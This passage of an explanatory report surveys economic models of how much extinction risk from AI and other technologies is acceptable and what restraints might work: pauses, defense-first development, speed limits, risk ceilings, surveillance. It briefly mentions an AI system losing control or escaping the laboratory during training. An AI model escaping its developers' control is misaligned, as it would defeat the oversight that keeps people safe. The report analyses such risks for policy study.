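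Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. For infinite consumption with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans don't change, because the future lost to extinction now counts for more. If people live twice as long, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations also live longer. His constant birth rate exaggerates this rise, since longer lives then make the population grow faster forever. But even with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a utilitarian should accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

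This seems to contradict Bostrom's argument that people who care about the distant future should put safety before speed. But Jones compares adopting the technology now with never having its benefits. Suppose instead that humanity will last 10,000 years, and that slower, safe research would double lifespans a century from now. Adopting the dangerous technology today then adds only one century of longer lives, and the acceptable risk falls from 50 to 0.5 percent. The case for taking the risk for the sake of future people is therefore much weaker if there is a safer way to develop the same medicine.

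Jones acknowledges that safety work might lower the risk, so waiting could be better than either of the two choices in his model. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people consider the chance of extinction worse, so their limits on acceptable risk should be lower than his.

### How much to spend on safety

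Jones begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by comparing the risk from AI with Covid. The United States gave up roughly 4 percent of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

If a life is worth $10 million, each person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to eliminate a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year of American output per person, which is about $85,000. How much people should actually spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and even a huge risk does not justify paying for safety research that accomplishes nothing. Spending 1 percent of output for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by more than 0.085 percentage points.

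In most of the cases Jones explores, the best policy is to spend at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no value. This conclusion is easier to accept than a precise limit on tolerable risk, because it requires only that the danger is not tiny and that money can reduce it somewhat. The second condition is the weaker one, because researchers have little evidence of how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, and the first billion probably removes more than the hundredth.

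### Why one model tolerates almost no risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter verdict in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals match human welfare, growth rises from 1.75 percent to perhaps 30 percent a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 45 percent if γ is 1, 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2. (One passage in the paper misprints the middle figure as 0.0028 percent.)

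Growiec and Prettner attribute the sudden drop to the upper limit on utility when γ exceeds 1. They are right, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Jones accepts a risk of almost 5 percent with γ at 2. The rest comes from where each model sets the point at which life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner set it at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For comparison, Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. When γ is 1.5, someone consuming 47,000 times the minimum has 99.5 percent of the wellbeing that consumption can provide. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption instead of six.

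Replacing 430 with six, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The claim that people should accept almost no risk therefore depends on an implied value of life about 70 times higher than the usual American estimates. Readers who find 16 percent far too high may be right, but they need another reason for a lower limit, such as a special concern about extinction.

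Discounting has an equally strong effect. The same planner, who refuses a 0.3 percent risk of immediate extinction, would accept certain extinction 196 years after the AI takes over. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, everything after year 196 is worth only 0.28 percent of the whole future, so losing all of it is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything today.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people should pay for safety. If γ is 1 and AI brings 30 percent growth, people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption growing at 30 percent a year would make up this eightfold cut in seven years, but the sacrifice is much harder to defend in the years before such growth begins. Like the $100,000 above, the 87.5 percent figure is the most that complete protection is worth, and the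 paper does not estimate what any amount of spending would achieve.

They also identify a problem that no choice of γ can solve. A few political leaders and company executives will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and they may be far more willing to take risks than the people whose lives depend on it. If so, we could work out the best level of risk for an average person and still know little about the level these decision-makers will choose.

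### Pausing science for a year

AI is a special case because its supporters expect enormous benefits from a single technology. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy considers science in general, comparing a world in which it continues with one in which it pauses for a year. The pause delays improvements in health and income, but also the biological knowledge that could let people engineer worse pandemics.

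Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 1 percent among experts and 0.01 percent among superforecasters. He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that his model no longer applies, which limits how far ahead he counts ordinary benefits. If he leaves out the risk that civilization ends, the returns to science are strongly positive, even after he subtracts the deaths from smaller engineered pandemics. If he includes that risk, the result depends on whose forecasts he uses and how much he values the distant future.

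A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each year of science improves life by 1 percent of its present level, and that we discount the future by 2 percent a year. A year's pause would then lose each person the equivalent of half a good year. The experts' forecast amounts to a risk of about 0.013 percent a year. If a pause removes one year of that risk, and the discounted future is worth about 75 years like this one, the pause gains each person about a hundredth of a year. The loss from pausing is therefore about 50 times the gain on the experts' forecast, and about 5,000 times the gain on the superforecasters'.

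In this example, the pause becomes the better choice if survival is worth more than about 3,900 present years on the experts' forecast, or 390,000 on the superforecasters'. A future of a billion years would justify the pause on either forecast. But with a constant risk of one in six per century, the future in Thorstad's model is worth only 500 years, and science should continue even on the experts' forecast.

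The example assumes that the dangerous period will end on a fixed date, so starting it a year later makes it shorter. If the danger can end only through scientific advances, such as better vaccines, a pause also delays the end and may gain nothing. Even if science as a whole had a negative return, it would not follow that every field should pause.

### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations and asks when people alive today should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares them to a heart patient who will soon die without a dangerous operation. Some 170,000 people die every day, so going without such AI is not safe either.

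In the simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life as long as

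(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below 97 percent. No increase in wealth enters the calculation. If superintelligence could extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years were twice as good as years today.

The figure of 97 percent does not mean that people should launch a system that is 90 percent likely to kill them. A patient who would accept a dangerous operation may still do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year before the launch and m₁ of 0.07 percent afterwards, while safety research lowers the risk of the launch at a steady rate r. Waiting another year costs the people who die in the meantime their chance at a much longer life, but it improves the odds for everyone else. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

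(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If it is already lower than that, people should launch at once. The table gives the results for four rates of safety progress.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
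| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14 years instead of 31 in the first row, but that does not fit the formula. Waits are longest when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. They are shorter when research is fast, because the work is soon done, or when it is useless, because people gain nothing by waiting.

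Several of the waits are probably too short, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time. Its rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean 200 million annual deaths among eight billion people, but about 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent. Most people alive today are not close to death, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model assumes. The death rate will rise as the present population ages. If it averages about 0.9 percent by the time of the launch and safety improves by 10 percent a year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 7 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, that takes about ten years instead of eight months. The correction doesn't change the 97 percent figure, but it weakens the conclusion that long waits are rarely worthwhile.

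Discounting also matters a great deal here. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, most of the 1,400 years count for little, and the limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 72 percent. People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. But without discounting, the curvature he takes from health research lowers the limit only to about 93 percent. This curvature applies to years of life and is different from γ, which applies to consumption.

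### When to wait, and for whom

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, and then to slow down as they use up the easier improvements. In one scenario, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months and by 5 percent a year for the next five years. With a starting risk of 20 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and life twice as good after launch, the best pause is 1.3 years. He therefore recommends quickly reaching the ability to launch and pausing just before using it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This recommendation depends on the assumption that safety research will be most productive at that point, and nobody has direct evidence for it.

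In the model, people launch the finished system sooner if it repeatedly passes tests and keep working if it fails. The tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they can show that a system is extremely dangerous. They help only if the people in charge are willing to postpone the launch if the results are bad.

Progress in ordinary medicine would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People would then lose less by waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence than they would now lose by waiting ten. Someone who wants longer lives could therefore support medical research and still oppose rapid progress in AI. It is uncertain how far that research can succeed without advanced AI.

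The old and the young should also want different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best wait under the timing formula is four months for someone with about ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are badly off usually favors an earlier launch, because the sick and poor have less to lose and the old have little time to wait. This argument assumes that the badly off would receive the new medicine, but many people already die of diseases that have cheap treatments.

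*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explicitly leaves out future generations, whether digital minds matter morally, and several more unusual questions, and it does not claim to settle the best policy. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a badly designed pause could drive research into secret military programs or turn into a permanent ban. An opening note tells readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that a planned analysis of existential risk for its own sake may never be written.

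### Objections to the life-expectancy test

One objection is that the test would approve monstrous treatments, such as one that gives 3 percent of people 1,400 more years of life and kills the other 97 percent. The average remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the treatment passes. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could stand for the expected fraction of people killed, so the formula gives the same result for this treatment as for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies.

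Equal chances do not seem enough to justify a shared gamble, even though the treatment sacrifices some people for others. Most people would presumably still refuse to allow the treatment if the survivors were chosen by lottery. Consent might make a difference, but although a patient can accept a dangerous operation for themselves, nobody can consent for eight billion people, including children and those who would rather live out their ordinary lives. An increase in average life expectancy is therefore not enough to justify imposing such a risk.

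The other large objection concerns future generations. It does not require a precise view about the moral status of people who may never exist, because people alive today may simply want humanity to continue. Suppose that each of them values its survival as much as W extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching is then worthwhile only if

x < 1,360/(1,400 + W).

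If W is 40, so that people care about humanity's future as much as about their own remaining lives, the limit is still 94 percent. If W is 1,360, it falls to 49 percent. For the limit to fall to 10 percent, W must be about 12,200, which is far more weight than most people seem to give anything beyond their own lives. But someone who counts every future life equally would set W much higher. Bostrom's minimum of 10^16 future lives, at 70 years each, comes to almost 90 million years for every person alive today, which lowers the limit to below 0.002 percent.

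The figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity would survive for a billion years without superintelligence. If humanity would instead destroy itself within a few centuries, W is much smaller, and a successful superintelligence might even prevent the destruction. Including future people therefore requires estimating the risk of going without a technology as well as the risk of using it. The life-expectancy test avoids this difficulty because it counts only people alive today, which is also why such enormous risks can pass it.

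### How the assumptions change the verdict

The table lists the highest one-time risk of extinction that is acceptable under each calculation. The alternative to taking the risk is doing without the technology, except in the last row, where it is waiting a century. The "Future people" column shows whether the calculation includes people not yet born. The discount rates for Jones are net of births. A dash means that the calculation doesn't use that feature.

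| Calculation | Curvature of utility (γ) | Gain in lifespan | Discount rate | Future people | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | 1.01 | none | 1% | yes | 35% |
| Jones, 10% growth | 2 | none | 1% | yes | 4.9% |
| Jones, 10% growth | 2 | 100 to 200 years | 1% | yes | 29% |
| Jones, infinite consumption | 2 | none | −0.45% | yes | 3.1% |
| Jones, infinite consumption | 2 | 100 to 200 years | −0.45% | yes | 91% |
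| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | 1 | none | 3% | yes | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | 1.5 | none | 3% | yes | 0.28% |
| The same, with Jones's value of life | 1.5 | none | 3% | yes | 16% |
| Bostrom | – | 40 to 1,400 years | 0 | no | 97% |
| Bostrom, discounted | – | 40 to 1,400 years | 3% | no | 44% |
| Bostrom, smaller gain | – | 40 to 60 years | 0 | no | 33% |
| Bostrom, with 10^16 future lives | – | 40 to 1,400 years | 0 | yes | under 0.002% |
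| Lifespans doubled now instead of in a century, 10,000-year future | – | doubled | 0 | yes | 0.5% |

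## Choosing what to delay, speed up or restrict

The limits calculated above mostly assume that people either accept a dangerous technology or go without it. But people can usually also develop a defense first, adopt the technology slowly enough to notice harm, cap the danger it creates each month, or control who uses it. Each option reduces some risks and leaves others unchanged, and several can backfire.

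### Developing the defense first

Suppose that a method for engineering pathogens creates a hazard of 0.5 percent a year until a reliable defense arrives 20 years later. The cumulative hazard is 0.005 × 20 = 0.1, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. If researchers finish the defense ten years sooner, the chance falls to 4.9 percent. Delaying the pathogen method by ten years without delaying the defense has the same effect. Delaying both by ten years changes who is alive to face the danger but leaves the chance at 9.5 percent, because the gap between them is still 20 years. A slowdown that makes all research take 50 percent longer widens the gap to 30 years and raises the chance to 14 percent.

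This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, which Bostrom recommends. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up: those that make a dangerous technology safer to use, those that defend against it, and substitutes that do the same job with less danger. Governments did this with energy when they paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal. The strategy works only if funders can foresee which technologies will do harm and can change when technologies arrive. Sandbrink and his coauthors think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

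Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up defenses that work without a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air against disease and more secure software against cyberattacks. He argued that where defense is easier than attack, small communities can stay safe without submitting to a powerful protector. He doubted that this approach would be enough if superintelligent AI came soon. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested holding people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

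Speeding up a defense has a practical advantage over delaying a weapon, because one government or foundation can fund the defense without anyone else's agreement. The work mainly requires money and scientists' time. Companies will probably invest too little in defenses, because preventing a pandemic earns little money.

The example assumes a perfect defense, but few defenses are. If this one stops only 80 percent of the danger, a hazard of 0.1 percent a year remains after it arrives, and the chance of catastrophe over a century is 16.5 percent. Bringing the defense forward ten years lowers that chance to 13.1 percent. Making the defense 95 percent effective without changing its date lowers the chance to 11.3 percent. Over several centuries, the quality of a defense therefore matters more than the date it arrives.

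### When the defense helps attackers too

The usual objection is that many technologies serve both attack and defense. Researchers testing a vaccine against diseases that don't exist yet may want to know which changes would make a virus spread faster, which an attacker would also want to know. Software that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first. Von Neumann's claim that the parts of technology are inseparable is a general form of this objection.

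Whether the program lowers the risk depends on the size of the overlap. Suppose that the work needed to bring the defense forward ten years also brings the pathogen method forward by six. The gap is then 16 years instead of 20, and the chance of catastrophe is 7.7 percent. If the pathogen method comes 15 years sooner, the gap widens to 25 years and the program raises the chance to 11.8 percent. Even if the pathogen method comes no sooner, the program has no benefit if published defensive research doubles the yearly hazard to 1 percent, because ten years of exposure then carry about the same 9.5 percent risk as the original 20.

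Some defenses create danger even though attackers can't use them as weapons. A missile shield may be too weak to stop a full nuclear attack but strong enough to stop the few missiles an enemy has left after being struck first. Its owner then has more reason to strike first, and the enemy has more reason to fear such a strike. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason.

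Defenses should be chosen carefully, because some help attackers much more than others. Ventilation, protective masks and wastewater testing help against many diseases and reveal almost nothing to an attacker about how to make one. Studying how to make viruses more dangerous is much harder to justify as defense, because attackers can use the results immediately, while defenders can use them only after years of further work.

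### Adopting a technology slowly

Sometimes nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, so there is no particular weapon to delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a productive technology that may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call the discovery of those uses a disaster. In their model, some sectors that already use the technology cannot give it up after a disaster, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

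Society learns by waiting. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is still to come, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if there is one. Each year without a disaster lowers μ:

change in μ per year = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

Sectors where misuse would do little damage should adopt first, and the others should follow as μ falls. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to abandon it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows 2 percent a year, and the table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new one.

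| Years from now | Chance a disaster is still to come | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first few decades, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Its damage would grow as fast as its benefits, so being unable to abandon it would be worse. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

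Unregulated companies would adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order, since a dangerous use can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A tax on each sector equal to the damage its companies ignore would correct both problems, but a regulator would need to know a great deal about every sector to set it. A simpler rule bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and lets the others choose. The EU's AI Act is roughly similar, since it puts stricter duties on uses it classes as high risk.

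The timetable of 40 to 60 years depends heavily on assumptions. If a disaster took ten years on average to appear instead of 20, the technology growing 2.6 percent a year should reach every sector in about 32 years instead of 43. The 20 percent starting chance comes from doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to include lesser harms. The model also leaves out extinction, after which nobody could switch back or learn anything.

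### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discover the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this assumption matters a great deal. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using the technology. If the technology is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm by the second is also x.

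Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, that the chance of this is 20 percent, and that the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. The best policy for the first period is then:

- If people learn by using the technology and can give it up later, they should adopt it everywhere at once.
- If they learn by using it but can't give it up, they should adopt it in 69 percent of the economy.
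- If they can't give it up, but laboratory tests would reveal any harm with a probability above 37 percent, they should wait and adopt nothing.

In the first case, full adoption is worthwhile at up to a 39 percent chance of harm. (A sign error in the formula in Gans's draft would give 61 percent.) At 35 percent, society expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second, because it keeps the technology only if it proves harmless. A government that delays a reversible technology until it understands the harms may therefore be waiting for evidence that only use can provide.

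This is a strong argument for trying out AI tutors or new crops, where early harm would be limited and people could stop. It does not apply to a technology whose first serious failure might kill everyone. Reversibility is also hard to judge in advance. A company that has dismissed its translators, for example, may struggle to rehire them. A small trial can provide most of the information if harm shows up at small scale, but some harms appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. Nobody could have learned from a few hundred cars how much traffic would warm the planet.

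### Speed limits

Regulators rarely know which kind of learning applies, and the company developing the technology usually knows more than they do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes an adaptive speed limit, a rule meant to work well despite these gaps in the regulator's knowledge. The regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology at each date and revises later limits as evidence comes in. A company pays nothing while it stays below the limit, and it may not exceed it. Scale can mean how widely people use the technology or how powerful it is, and the model assumes that nobody can reduce it once it has grown.

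The regulator sets the speed limit at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. In the example with 69 percent adoption, a company that bears half the damage would want to adopt everywhere at once. The limit would be 69 percent in the first period, then rise to 100 percent if no harm had appeared.

The rule works because the company in the model is always at least as willing to take risks as society is, since it either suffers less from the harm or takes a larger share of the gains. If it still chooses to stay below the limit, what it privately knows must be bad enough that society would want it to slow down too. Society therefore does at least as well as it would if the regulator steered the technology directly, whatever the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule can guarantee society more in the worst case.

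They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. With some other rules, a company could rush ahead in the hope that the regulator would then relax them. A speed limit depends on the evidence and the date, so a company gains nothing by breaking it early. If the extra time also lets people build institutions or protective technology, the same kind of rule is still best, but with a lower or higher limit to account for this.

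The guarantee is weaker in practice because the model has one company and no rivals, so nobody loses a market or a war by obeying. The model also assumes that the regulator wants what society wants and that nobody can exceed the limit unnoticed. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. Their result is useful mainly to a government that has already decided to restrain a technology and must choose between a speed limit and a tax.

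### Capping the danger and the delay

A risk ceiling limits the danger itself. In the AI pacing model described earlier, Gan combines a ceiling on the monthly hazard of losing control of AI with a deadline that allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. Whether a regulator can promise to meet both limits depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody knows.

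Without any safety research, the final AI system in Gan's scenario would have 57 times the permitted hazard. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it within the limit. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 30. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the safety work would take more than 30 months, and no plan could meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

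The plan to do a year of safety research and then develop the models at the original pace keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, it is unknown whether any plan would do so. At 69 percent, the plan leaves the 8 percent chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. That entire loss comes at the start, because customers get no services until development ends in month 30.

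These figures are based on judgments. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's opinion, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes. The figure for the productivity of safety research is derived from another of the project's opinions, that outside assessment of each company's risk would cut the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the pause to have this effect, a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. No experiment supports this number, and it could be wrong by much more than the difference between 57 and 69 percent.

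If safety research is less productive than assumed, a ceiling on monthly risk leads to a longer delay, which grows from 12 months at the assumed productivity to 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power don't change the dates, so the risk rises instead. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that sets aside 25 percent of computing power for safety, about 8 percent for making models more capable and the rest for customers raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Requiring laboratories to do their research with older models raises it by 17 points.

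The timing of a pause matters too. About three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months of development. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing used for research moved to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Even a short pause near the end can raise that chance, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. If early safety research loses half its value as models improve, and later research is three times as productive, the best time for the pause moves to the ninth month, but the pause then cuts the chance only to 27 percent.

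A low monthly ceiling can also give a false sense of safety. The scenario's ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together. If the hazard stayed at that level for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. A limit on the total danger over the whole period would avoid this. Either limit requires assessors who can measure the hazard of a system that has not yet failed and distinguish safety research from work that simply makes AI more capable.

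### Watching people and binding states

The measures so far restrain the people who develop or sell a technology, but they do little once thousands of others can use it to kill on a large scale. Bostrom begins with narrow controls for that case. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biological laboratories, require licenses for amateurs, and restrict access to some advanced instruments. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. These steps would slow some useful research and frustrate many honest scientists, but they would not much affect most people's lives.

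Narrow controls protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. Nick Bostrom argues that a general defense against any cheap weapon of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. He imagines each person wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which he ironically calls the "freedom tag". Software would interpret the recordings, and officers would respond when it detected something suspicious. In some cases the system would have to be in place before the dangerous invention was made, since somebody might use the invention within a few days.

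Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. In the earlier example, 10,000 people could destroy civilization and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. To bring the risk over a century from 63 percent down to 1 percent, the police would have to stop 99 percent of attempts. If a million people had the ability, they would have to stop 99.99 percent. The police would also have to deal with 8,000 false alarms a day if the software wrongly flagged one person in a million daily.

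Surveillance inside each country does not stop governments from racing to build weapons or striking first. For those dangers, Bostrom wants stronger global governance, meaning a reliable way to settle disputes between states even when their vital security is at stake. He recommends building it in relatively peaceful times. It would also help with harm that no single actor can cause, such as severe global warming.

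The most serious objection to both remedies is that they could produce a permanent tyranny. A government that sees everything can find every opponent before a revolt begins, and a world government leaves people no free country to flee to. Caplan's fear of unification and Ćirković's fear that repression creates the people it is meant to catch both apply here.

Bostrom accepts that surveillance and global governance could protect despots and leave the world with a single point of failure, but he argues that these risks must be weighed against what could happen without such measures. Even people who deeply distrust their government would presumably accept more surveillance if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He thinks the strength of the case for these measures is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and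 he does not claim to have settled whether the world should adopt either one.

Whether his reply succeeds depends on how many people are able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that perfect surveillance removes the whole risk from easy mass destruction over a century, but has a one-in-five chance of producing a permanent tyranny that destroys 90 percent of the value of the future. The expected loss from surveillance is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent. Without surveillance, the risk of catastrophe reaches 18 percent when about 2,000 people are able to cause one. If 10,000 people have the ability, surveillance is much better. If only 100 do, surveillance prevents a 1 percent risk but brings an expected loss of 18 percent.

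The reply has merit, but its comparison is not quite fair, because humanity could recover from devastation in Bostrom's sense but might never recover from a permanent tyranny. Anyone worried mainly about permanent loss should therefore ask for evidence for the stricter version of his hypothesis. Nobody neutral is available to estimate the two probabilities either, since the officials who judge the danger would be the ones who gain the power. Narrow controls on materials and equipment carry much less of this risk, so it makes sense to use them wherever they are enough.

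### Fitting the restraint to the danger

Measures that work by delay can't reduce the danger from existing nuclear arsenals. These arsenals create state risk, which accumulates for as long as they exist, and only fewer weapons, better safeguards or better relations between their owners can reduce it.

| Danger | Restraint that suits it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A foreseeable weapon that a defense can block | Develop the defense first and limit access to the weapon | The research helps attackers more than defenders |
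| Harm that people can notice and undo | Use the technology early and watch closely | People come to depend on it |
| Harm that builds up gradually and is hard to undo | Slow adoption or a speed limit | The harm appears only at large scale |
| A single dangerous step, such as launching a very powerful AI | A risk ceiling, with the extra time spent on safety research | The research achieves little, or nobody can measure the risk |
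| Easy mass destruction with no defense | Controls on materials and equipment, with broad surveillance only if these fail | Surveillance becomes a tool of permanent rule |
| Arms races and fear of a first strike | Enforceable agreements between states | A state cheats, or the enforcer becomes a tyrant |
| An invention with few benefits and no good defense | Refuse to develop it | Someone builds it anyway |

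Mirror bacteria belong in the last row. Chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including drugs, without creating an organism that reproduces, so not building one would sacrifice few benefits. No known defense would protect the world's forests and oceans, so a delay until one exists could last centuries. A new vaccine method is nearly the opposite case, because it saves many lives and people can stop using it if it proves harmful. AI fits several rows, because the same system may be a useful product, a tool for attackers and a danger in its own right. Slowing its sale to the public would not stop a model from escaping the laboratory during training.

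## Judging whether restraint can hold

A rule against a dangerous invention achieves little if somebody builds it anyway. Von Neumann expected selective restraint to fail for this reason, and several later writers think restraint can only delay an invention. The historical record is more mixed, and the events of 2026 have added a good deal of evidence.

### The claim that restraint only delays

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Ignoring one line of research does not prevent this, because people may reach the same capability by another route, or better instruments and theories may make the ignored route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. Suppose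 an invention would cost $1 billion to develop today and the cost halves every ten years. It would cost about $1 million after a century and about $1,000 after two, so a ban that at first had to bind only a few governments would by then have to bind almost everyone.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be too hard to reach however long people try, or people might continue their research but never develop some technology within their reach, which is what lasting restraint would mean. The conjecture sets no date, so it could be true in the very long run even if a dangerous capability remains undeveloped for the next five centuries. It also doesn't imply that people will use every capability they have. Bostrom writes that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, so someone who accepts the conjecture can still try to influence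 that order, for example by working to develop a vaccine before anyone can make the pathogen.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. Part of their evidence is that separate inventors often succeed at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the modern method of smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Civilizations that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies and institutions. Before they met, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, standing armies and cities laid out in grids.

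Simultaneous discovery shows that stopping one inventor is useless, but nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell, so it does not show that a general refusal would fail. The Aztec comparison is better evidence that societies develop technologies in the same order than that they do so at the same pace. When Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had no iron tools, ocean-going ships or guns, although smiths in the Near East had worked iron for well over 2,000 years. A delay that long would more than cover the centuries this report considers.

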